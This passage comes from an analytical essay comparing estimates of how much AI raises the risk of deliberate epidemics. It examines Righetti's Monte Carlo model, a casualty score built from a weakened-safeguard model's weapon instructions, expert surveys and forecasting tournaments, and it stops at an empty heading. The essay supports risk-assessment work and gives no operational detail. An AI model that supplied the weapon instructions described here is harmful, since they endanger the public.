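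From case studies and forecasts, Righetti estimates that about a third of the people who put a month into such a project would put in three, and only 8% would last a year. But the panel's forecasts imply that people who keep going for at least six months account for 85% of the graduates' chance of success. To make a large difference, AI would have to enable people who would otherwise give up sooner to succeed.

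The figures for the practical side come from an odd collection of comparisons. In one database, 45% of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, but only 21% of attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents did. Two of 32 plots against American presidents injured their target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists came off. Righetti adjusted upwards from such rates, because anyone who has already made a virus is probably more capable than the average plotter. (In his summary table this row has the label "% would still be caught or stopped", but the totals make sense only if the figures are success rates.)

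Righetti calculates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that a known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He gives the 2025 panel little weight on this question because its answers split into two opposing groups.

### What the AI scenario changes

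For people with doctorates, the yearly chance that somebody makes and releases a virus is

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.6%.

Graduates add about 0.16% and everyone else about 0.05%, which brings the yearly chance of a release to 0.8%. If one release in five becomes an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%. People with doctorates are about a sixth of those able to carry out an attack but account for three quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as graduates to try.

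In the AI scenario, he changes several inputs besides the ten-point rise. The next table applies the changes one at a time, using the central figures.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Success among people with doctorates rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
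| People without doctorates become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The last figure is slightly above the published 1.05%, which comes from simulations. A trial of graduates would measure only the first change, which roughly triples the risk. The other changes are guesses about what else would happen if AI were that good. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the last change, which assumes that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. That assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could confirm it.

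Righetti doesn't raise any input to account for help with attack planning, the second condition in the headline. Righetti assumes that this help roughly offsets the lower ability of the newly capable people, so the practical success rate stays the same.

In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year because Righetti raises the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

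### Why the death toll looks too low

Multiplying an increase of 0.85 percentage points by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 21,000 expected deaths a year. The published figure is 12,000, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

The gap arises because 12,000 is the difference between two medians. Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each of which picked a random value for every input from its range and multiplied the values together. The median, or middle result, was 2,000 deaths a year without the AI capabilities and 14,000 with them. His ranges have a long tail of high values. If deaths per epidemic follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% chance of falling between 100,000 and 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in his table is therefore close to a mean, while the middle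 result of the simulations depends more on the median number of deaths per epidemic.

But expected deaths are an average, so the mean is the right figure. Righetti's 90% ranges for the totals are 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the capabilities and 1,200 to 305,000 with them. If those totals are also roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or 8,000 and 58,000. By that calculation, the scenario adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year. Most of them come from the small chance that several inputs are near the top of their ranges at once.

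The $100 billion figure comes from valuing each of the 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million, based on US government guidance. Righetti notes that lower values are defensible for the world as a whole. At $3 million per death, one of the alternatives he lists, the total is $36 billion.

### The share of people who try

The ranges for two inputs, the share of people who try and the deaths per epidemic, each span a factor of 100. Records of past epidemics at least constrain the estimate of deaths. To estimate the share who try, Righetti has to infer how many people would attempt something that nobody is known to have done.

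He compares it with other rare acts. Past cases of terrorists seeking biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. For plots to assassinate American presidents, the main text gives 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which appears to be a slip. An appendix uses the same 32 plots among some 175 million adults since the Second World War to calculate a rate of one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because 175 million people over nearly 80 years is more than 13 billion person-years. The slip may have raised the final figure of 0.03, which lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

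The same appendix gives an overall estimate of one person in a billion each year, or 0.001 per million, which is much lower than the main table's. If that rate is right for graduates, and the rate for the third group is also 30 times lower, the scenario raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.12% to 0.27%, roughly doubling it instead of increasing it sevenfold. Nearly all of the risk then comes from people with doctorates.

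Each rate implies a number of attempts that can be compared with the public record. At 0.03 per million, 20 million graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in three decades. Righetti counts about two comparable cases in that time. At 0.001 per million, they would make one attempt every 50 years. The public record fits the lower rate somewhat better, but it may miss most attempts. It contains about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

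*N*, the number of people who try, is about 2.6 a year across the three groups in the main table, and the third group accounts for two of those. Security agencies may know whether the total is roughly correct.

The effect of this input also depends on the others. Righetti finds that raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million alone leaves the median below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier and publicity about AI makes it more tempting, an analyst who studies the two effects separately will underestimate the risk.

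### The eleven reviewers

Six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft in the spring of 2025 and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the scenario, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The report therefore contains two sets of headline figures, Righetti's own and the reviewers', and the 0.6% belongs to the reviewers' set.

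The similarity between the two sets of estimates is weak evidence that either is right. The reviewers could see Righetti's reasoning and numbers, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. They also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

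For the six experts alone, the median chance of an epidemic triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median for deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. As with the 2025 panel, these medians may come from different people, so dividing deaths by the chance of an epidemic may not give any one expert's view of how deadly an epidemic would be.

The comments are more useful than the medians because they identify particular inputs. Four reviewers thought that a technical education makes people less likely to turn to terrorism, and two thought the opposite. If people with doctorates attempt attacks only as often as graduates do, the baseline risk falls by two thirds, to about 0.05%, but the risk in the AI scenario is still about 0.9%, so AI increases the risk 17-fold instead of sevenfold.

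### A casualty score for a model's instructions

Kim and Potluri's *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) starts from a model's written answers instead of a trial with people. They asked a small open model with weakened safeguards how to make several weapons and split its answers into steps. They estimated each step's chance of working from the success rate on the 20 most similar items in a set of past results, which included academic test questions. They multiplied these chances together, then multiplied the result by the average number of people killed or injured in past attacks and accidents with the same agent.

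For anthrax, the estimated chance of success was 1.18% and the historical average was about 50 casualties, which gives a score of 0.58 per incident. For sarin, a chemical weapon, the estimated chance was 0.82% and the average was 2,315 casualties, which gives a score of 18.94. Kim and Potluri then multiplied each score by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get "cumulative" scores of 17.5 and 568 casualties a year.

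The annual scores would be forecasts only if 30 people a year attempted each kind of attack using this model. Mass murderers overwhelmingly choose guns and other simple weapons, so the true number is surely far lower. Kim and Potluri also did not estimate the same person's chance of success without AI, so even an accurate score would combine the risk the model adds with the risk that exists without it.

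The estimated chances of success are doubtful too. Two annotators with doctorate-level expertise put the anthrax instructions at 16.5%, 14 times the automatic estimate, which would raise the score from 0.58 to about 8. For sarin they gave 0.5%, slightly below the automatic estimate. Kim and Potluri calculate that variation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%, but this applies to probabilities that vary around their own average. If the estimates for all ten steps in a set of instructions are 10% too high, the final probability is 2.6 times too high.

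Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate and consider it more reliable for comparing safeguards. That use is reasonable, because a drop in the score after a developer adds a filter is informative even if the score's absolute level is wrong. To estimate biological risk from it, they would need step probabilities from real laboratory work, a baseline without AI and a defensible number of attempts. They would also need to include contagious agents, which cause most of the expected deaths in scenarios like Righetti's and which a historical average for anthrax can't represent.

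### SaferAI's method and its test on hacking

The research group SaferAI has a more general method. Murray and colleagues estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm it does. They first make these estimates for a world without AI, then adjust each one using specialists' answers to the questions about test tasks described earlier. Like Righetti, they combine the ranges by simulation.

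Murray, Quarks and colleagues intend their method to cover biological weapons, but the application they have published is to hacking. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), they modelled nine kinds of attack and measured harm in dollars. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. Nine security experts made the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts made them for the rest. The language models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of the increases in the number of attackers and in the damage were often much smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

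Hacking is easier to model than biological attacks because it happens constantly. Analysts can start from incident reports, and specialists know roughly what the figures should be. As a test, SaferAI changed three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to check, and the reviewer objected to all three. A biologist would probably not spot a false figure for the share of graduates who would attempt a deliberate epidemic.

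A biological version would need its own scenarios, a baseline, different tests, and harm measured in deaths. Murray and colleagues prefer a small number of substantial tasks, ranked by difficulty, on which the best models still score well below full marks. Much of the published evidence on biology instead comes from sets of short questions, and models already beat specialists on several of these sets. Biology has one advantage, since the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline.

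Murray and colleagues also warn against splitting an attack into too many steps. Each step becomes easier to estimate, but the analyst may leave out routes a real attacker would find, and experts may have different routes in mind when they estimate different steps. Kim and Potluri's approach is especially prone to this problem because it follows a single set of written instructions and assumes the attacker never checks or corrects them.

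### Whether multiplying guesses misleads

One of Righetti's reviewers worried that the process would "compound any errors in estimation" and said it was easy to lose track of one's own view while following it. Critics of such models similarly object that "0.15%" looks like a measurement, although it is a guess made by multiplying six other guesses. Righetti gives a range of 0.02% to 1.4% for that figure, but people who quote it can easily leave the range out.

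Errors compound more when they are related. Suppose each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, and the product will usually be within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If one bias pushes all six the same way by the full factor of three, the product is wrong by a factor of 729. Righetti warned the reviewers about one such bias, using average success rates for people who have already passed the earlier steps. He also asked them for an overall estimate, so that they could depart from the product if it looked wrong.

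Printing the range addresses false precision but not shared bias, and the main defence against bias is letting other people inspect the inputs. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a purely verbal assessment does not. Righetti's report supports this argument, partly through its mistakes. Because he published the rates and how he derived them, a reader can find the slip over assassination plots, replace 0.03 with 0.001 and get a twofold increase instead of a sevenfold one. He also put the model online so that readers can enter their own figures. If he had written only that AI "could significantly increase" the risk, the same slip might have influenced that sentence without anyone knowing.

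This defence fails when an analyst can't publish the reasoning. Righetti withholds most of the evidence on whether a release would become an epidemic, because discussing which viruses might work could help an attacker. Readers therefore can't check the 20% estimate, although they can replace it with their own. If the true figure is 2%, every death toll in the report is ten times too high.

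## Why the published probabilities differ

Righetti puts the current yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15%, and the 2025 expert panel put the chance of a human-caused one at 0.3%. In a survey published in June 2026, experts gave a 21% chance of an AI-related catastrophe involving weapons or cyberattacks. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions, since the survey covers five years instead of one and its respondents could count a catastrophe in which nobody died.

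### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 categories of harm. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the survey in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each category they knew about, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to September 2030. Between rounds, they read one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

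Respondents considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

Biological weapons could fall into either of two categories. The first covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons of any kind or cause mass harm. Its average probability of catastrophe was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The second covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. Its averages were 21.5% and 12%. Saeri and colleagues write that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon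 plausibly belongs in both, so a reader can't add the two categories' probabilities. They give no separate probability for biological weapons.

A catastrophe in this survey means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in any of eight other areas, such as a power failure across several countries or a global loss of privacy. One respondent wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, and treated that amount as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. Someone who reasons this way could put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths. If 15 of the 84 respondents who claimed expertise in the weapons category answered like that, they alone would add about 18 points to the average.

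The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. A respondent with no opinion who spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%. Perhaps nobody did exactly that, but even with mitigations, the average for catastrophe was at least 5% in all 24 categories, including exposure to toxic content.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance at one in five that AI would acquire "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do enough damage to kill millions of people. That sentence omits the assumption that nobody adds safeguards and the purely financial catastrophes included in the estimate. It also makes gaining a capability sound like part of the forecast, when respondents were estimating the harm that would follow.

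The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. In the paper, 18 separate categories each reached 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. Taking the averages at face value, that probability is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for a single category. It would be 85% if the 18 categories were independent and each had a 10% chance, but the researchers think catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated.

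### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, forecast disasters of several kinds and tried to change one another's minds. The biological questions did not require AI to play any part. These are the median answers given in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

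| Question | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Number of biological attacks killing over 1,000, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
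| Number killing over 100,000, by non-state groups | 0.038 | 0 |
| Number killing over 100,000, by states | 0.15 | 0 |

The two groups roughly agreed about natural pathogens but differed a hundredfold on extinction from engineered ones. The organisers asked the 10% and extinction questions in surveys before and after the tournament and kept them out of its discussions. They feared that written arguments would give somebody dangerous ideas. These medians come from the second survey, which only seven biorisk experts answered.

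Those experts were probably more worried than their profession as a whole. When a reader raised this, the organisers (including Williams, a co-author of the post) agreed it was likely, because they had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, or some 80 million people, was about one in ten, yet their median estimate of the number of attacks killing over 100,000 people was zero. Accidents or attacks after 2050 could explain part of this difference. The post suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to specific causes. Some may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which for a rare event is zero, when asked for the expected number.

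### The same period for every figure

If the chance of an event is *p* in each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 2025 panel's annual probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% become 1.5% and 7.3% over the survey's five years. Multiplying by the number of years gives almost the same answer for small chances and short periods, but gives too high a figure over longer ones. Teams in the tournament most often put the historical rate at which pathogens kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. (The panel's 0.3% is unrelated and is for a far smaller event.) Over the 78 years to 2100, that rate gives 21% to 24%, while multiplication would give 23% to 27%. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was only 3.63%, mainly because they thought modern medicine had made such disasters much rarer.

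The table converts the main forecasts to five years.

| Forecast | Event | Published figure | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 panel, no condition | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 1.5% |
| 2025 panel, if AI matches top virologists | The same | 1.5% in 2028 | 7.3% |
| Righetti, without new AI capabilities | Deliberate epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 0.7% |
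| Righetti, AI scenario | The same | 1.05% a year | 5.1% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Use or escape of a novel weapon | 0.005% to 2% a decade | 0.0025% to 1% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Attack by a non-state group, over 100,000 deaths | 0.038 events by 2050 | 0.7% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| 2022 biorisk experts | The same | 10.25% by 2100 | 0.7% |
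| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | AI-related catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks | 21% over five years | 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with mitigations | The same | 12% over five years | 12% |

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few of these forecasters believe. If the risk rises as technology improves, most of the tournament's 4% falls in the second half of the century, and the risk for the next five years is below 0.3%.

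On this basis, the biological forecasts with no special condition range from almost zero to 1.5%. The survey's 21% is still 14 times the highest of these forecasts.

### What still differs

A larger death toll should get a lower probability, but how much lower depends on how deadly the forecaster expects epidemics to be. In the tournament, superforecasters' median probability for a toll of 10% of humanity was a fifth of their median for 1%. Among biorisk experts, it was under a third. If the same ratios applied to the panel's five-year figure of 1.5% for 100,000 deaths, the figure for a million deaths, the survey's threshold, would be between 0.3% and 0.4%.

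The forecasts also include different causes. The Forecasting Research Institute counted laboratory accidents in the panel's event, but Righetti leaves them out. Neither forecast requires AI to have been involved, whereas the survey asked only about harm from AI. If AI contributed to half of the epidemics that kill a million people, the part of the panel's forecast that overlaps with the survey's would be about 0.2%.

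The panel's forecast and the survey's 21% are therefore compatible if about 0.2 points of the 21 are attributed to biology and the rest to cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses. But a respondent who attributed ten points to biology would put the biological risk at fifty times the panel's forecast. Some respondents did have biology in mind, including one who wrote that specialised biology models pose "massive" risks if they advance. The survey did not ask for the biological share, so nobody can tell which attribution is closer to the typical respondent's.

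The choice of safeguards accounts for less of the difference. Mitigations lowered the survey's average from 21% to 12%, or by about two fifths. The panel's two precautions cut its forecast by about two thirds, but those were specific measures aimed at biology.

The survey and the panel also consulted different people. To qualify for the survey, experts needed either two years of relevant work on AI or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They did not need to know any biology. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. The survey's figures are also means, while the panel's are medians.

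The next table separates gaps that a difference in definition could explain from gaps between people who answered the same question.

| Figures compared | Size of gap | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's 21% and the panel's 1.5%, both over five years | 14-fold | Mostly definition; any disagreement about biology is hidden |
| Panel's 0.3% and 1.5% | Fivefold | Neither; the second figure assumes that AI passes a test |
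| Panel's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% | Twofold | Definition could explain all of it |
| Tournament groups on a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity | 2.6-fold | Disagreement |
| Tournament groups on extinction from an engineered pathogen | 100-fold | Disagreement, though with only seven experts |
| Middle half of the 77 forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial, 0.005% to 1% | 200-fold | Disagreement |

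The widest gaps are between people answering the same question, and the headline figures don't show them. A quarter of the panel's 77 forecasters gave a figure at least 30 times lower than Righetti's 0.15%, and another quarter gave one more than six times higher, even though the panel's overall figure of 0.3% was only twice Righetti's.

Some of this disagreement is about facts that forecasters could investigate. Participants in the tournament disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious, and about whether anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed. They also disagreed about which past cases to count. Most counted only attacks that had caused the specified number of deaths, which gave a historical rate of zero for most questions. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or groups that would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained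 one.

Past accuracy doesn't settle who is right. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the tournament's short-term questions, found no correlation between how accurate people had been on those questions and how high they put existential risk. Extending past trends was hard to beat on those questions.

### Figures that cannot be compared

The survey's 21% can't be compared with any estimate of biological risk, because converting periods or death tolls won't recover the biological share. The survey also gives a figure of 26.8%, which is the share of all the experts who put weapons and cyberattacks among the three categories that worried them most, not a probability of harm.

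Estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe do not indicate how often to expect an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the subject of the panel's question. The tournament post lists its own extinction results alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from pathogens by 2120. Unlike extinction, an existential catastrophe can include a collapse that leaves survivors, so the two figures describe different events.

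On the forecasting website Metaculus, 54 people gave a median probability of 5% in response to *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. This question covers yet another event and period. The event is defined by infections, and the 2009 influenza pandemic may have infected about a billion people while killing a few hundred thousand. The deadline also depends on when AGI arrives. Comparing the 5% with the panel's 0.3% would therefore require assuming a date for AGI and a death rate for the disease.

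## Why many documents give no number, and when a possibility is enough

The table sorts the documents discussed so far by the most informative claim each contains about biological harm. A statement that AI raises the risk, or leaves it unchanged, counts as a verbal likelihood, although it only compares the risk with an unstated level. The table leaves out commentaries, papers on method and work on hacking.

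| Document | Most informative claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| California's transparency act, 2025 | Models that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | Possibility claim |
| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | Capability tiers; no published probability | Possibility claim |
| Google DeepMind, framework, April 2026 | Help that causes "additional expected harm", with no figure | Possibility claim |
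| Meta, framework, 2026 | Models that "could substantially contribute" to a weapons scenario | Possibility claim |
| xAI, framework, June 2026 | Unpublished estimates and tiers | Possibility claim |
| National Academies, 2025 | Releases are "theoretically possible" | Possibility claim |
| CSIS, 2025 | Models "could soon drastically lower" barriers | Possibility claim |
| Open letter to US legislators, June 2026 | "A real possibility" that barriers erode | Possibility claim |
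| Anthropic, system cards | Uplift trials, expert testing and automated scores | Capability measurement |
| Google DeepMind and xAI, reports on single models | Test results | Capability measurement |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, risk analysis, 2025 | Most models may be in the yellow zone | Capability measurement |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Test scores, with "substantial uncertainty" about risk | Capability measurement |
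| Active Site, laboratory trial, 2026 | 5.2% of novices succeeded with models, 6.6% without | Capability measurement |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" (known weapons); "highly unlikely" (novel) | Verbal likelihood |
| Anthropic, August 2026, known weapons | "Low" | Verbal likelihood |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | "Significantly increased likelihood" of attacks | Verbal likelihood |
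| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Models did not measurably change the risk | Verbal likelihood |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024 | Models did not "meaningfully increase" the risk | Verbal likelihood |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | Models increase the risk | Verbal likelihood |
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Current assessments exaggerate the threat | Verbal likelihood |
| Survey of security experts, 2026 | 70% think AI meaningfully increases the risk, or soon will | Verbal likelihood |
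| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 21% over five years if nobody adds safeguards, for weapons and cyberattacks together | Conditional probability |
| Metaculus, 2024 | 5% within five years of AGI | Conditional probability |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 4% (superforecasters) or 10.25% (biorisk experts) by 2100 | Absolute probability |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 0.3% in 2028 | Absolute probability |
| Forecasters of the laboratory trial, 2026 | 0.3% in 2028, then 0.2% | Absolute probability |
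| Anthropic, August 2026, novel weapons | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade | Absolute probability |
| Kim and Potluri, 2025 | 0.58 casualties per anthrax incident | Expected deaths (in form) |
| Righetti, 2025 | 12,000 additional deaths a year in one AI scenario | Expected deaths |

Forecasters and modellers supply nearly all the numbers. Developers, legislators, think tanks and official bodies usually describe likelihood in words, if at all. The one clear exception is Anthropic's August range for novel weapons.

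### What thresholds are for

Developers write their frameworks mainly so that staff know when to add safeguards. A developer can argue that a capability threshold serves this purpose without an estimate of how likely an attack is. The Frontier Model Forum makes roughly this argument when it says that risk thresholds are hard to implement reliably. Anthropic wrote in February that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of an attack should be a high priority, and a company that believes this may see little need to measure the increase.

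This explanation fits the frameworks and system cards better than the risk reports. Once a model crosses a threshold, someone has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and that decision depends on likelihood. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers of models that can help with known weapons to argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". It concludes that it has made that argument for its own models. That conclusion is a claim about a change in probability, with no number attached to "significantly".

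thezvi doubts that developers apply their thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, thezvi would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way around it, and if a model fell just short but looked dangerous, the company would act anyway. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Opus 4. If thezvi is right, staff already form an overall judgement of the risk, and the threshold is only part of what they go on.

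New tests would show more reliably whether a model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but it would take a risk assessment to show how much more likely an attack had become. MCNAIR asked for new tests and independent risk assessments when reviewing Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, and knew of no automated test for the threshold newer than one from May 2026.

### Too little data

Authors who give no number most often cite the limits of the evidence. In February Anthropic wrote that "a great deal of uncertainty remains in current assessment methodologies", and that the threat from novel weapons is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations". In its August report, Anthropic was blunter about a different danger, AI that automates research. In a passage thezvi quotes, it wrote that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on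 a specific likelihood".

There are few public records of misuse. In *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, Zimmermann (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of this kind. Anthropic then disclosed the five cases mentioned earlier, but they don't give a rate of misuse.

Righetti reviews a long-running debate among specialists in terrorism about whether to quantify it. Many of them think that because attacks are rare, an analysis should be "semi-quantitative", with simple numbers alongside a discussion of the threat. But analysts have estimated the risks of bombs on passenger aircraft, nuclear terrorism and laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous. Righetti also cites a complaint that much of the terrorism literature consists of "rather vague and imprecise predictions", which suggests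 that avoiding numbers hasn't worked especially well for the field.

Sparse data justify a wide range, but they are a poor reason to give no range. In August, for example, Anthropic gave a numerical range for novel weapons but still gave its verdict on known weapons as a word, though it had much less data on the novel ones.

### Secrecy and legal exposure

Some information about biological weapons should stay private. In a passage on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives two reasons for removing text from a public report: the text would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Staff and some outside reviewers can read the removed parts.

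In the chapter on known weapons in Anthropic's February report, the marked redactions are in passages about safeguards, such as how the company vets users who are exempt from its filters and how it searches for ways around them. The passage on the likelihood of an attack has none. Secrecy therefore explains why outsiders can't estimate *f*, the chance that safeguards fail, but not why the report gives no probability of an attack.

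A total such as 0.2% a year would not help an attacker. A breakdown might, if it showed the step at which people usually fail, but an author can publish the total and keep the breakdown private. Righetti did something similar with the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Readers then have to trust the figure, unless someone with private access reviews the reasoning, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's argument about automated research.

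The suggestion that companies avoid numbers for fear of lawyers and investors comes from outside the companies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asks how the law firms working on Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings will describe the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor, and drafts its own version. The suggestion is speculative but plausible. After a disaster, a published estimate of 1% would help to show that the company had foreseen it, whereas investors are used to long lists of things that "could" go wrong.

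But AI executives have given far more alarming figures in public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk has put it at around 20%. Those are personal opinions, and a company may be more careful in a formal document. Still, Anthropic published its "1 in 50" less than a month before Semafor described lawyers working on Anthropic's listing. The National Academies and CSIS, which have no AI product to defend, also gave no probability.

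### Whether numbers mislead

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios, he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Estimates vary widely, which supports his view. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, also thinks any figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

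LeCun's comparison with nuclear war sets a rough upper limit on the probability, which shows how hard it is to do without probabilities. The biological forecasts are also better defined than probabilities of "doom", a word people may use for quite different events. The 2025 panel forecast the probability of an epidemic with a stated minimum death toll in a stated year.

Numbers mislead when news reports omit their conditions, as happened with the panel's 1.5% and the survey's 21%. But "highly unlikely" is also a guess, and readers can't tell what probability the writer meant by it.

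None of these five explanations accounts for the whole table. Incentives may explain much of the rest. California's law and the European Code both allow answers in words, and a number is easier to criticize than a word. When Anthropic published its range for novel weapons, thezvi objected to the inputs one by one, but could say of "low" and "very low" only that they seemed to have no strict definition. This explanation about incentives is an inference that no author has confirmed.

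### Fear and probability neglect

Leaving out the probability can do harm if readers don't supply a sensible one themselves. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that frightened people often don't, because they concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He calls this "quasi-rational", because it can't be fully rational to treat a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance.

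Two experiments in Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, show how strong the effect can be. In one, people said how much they would pay to eliminate a vividly described risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, and the amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to accept a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and the amount was the same for a 1% chance as for a certainty.

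The same neglect affects how people judge precautions. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010) that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventing it. Sunstein argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that terrorists exploit this neglect, which lets them produce public fear far greater than the expected harm.

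A sentence that combines "could" with millions of deaths can easily produce this reaction. But the experiments concerned people's own health and comfort, and the main readers of system cards are officials and specialists. Sunstein thinks experts pay closer attention to probability because they mostly care about the number of lives at stake. The arsenic experiment suggests that adding a number won't calm a frightened reader, since the participants had numbers and ignored the difference between them. A published probability is therefore most useful to people who will calculate with it.

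Neglect can also work in the other direction, when people treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminders of real disasters make people much more likely to protect themselves. So a writer who believes governments underrate epidemics might reasonably open with the worst case. That may get governments' attention, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend.

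### The case for thinking in possibilities

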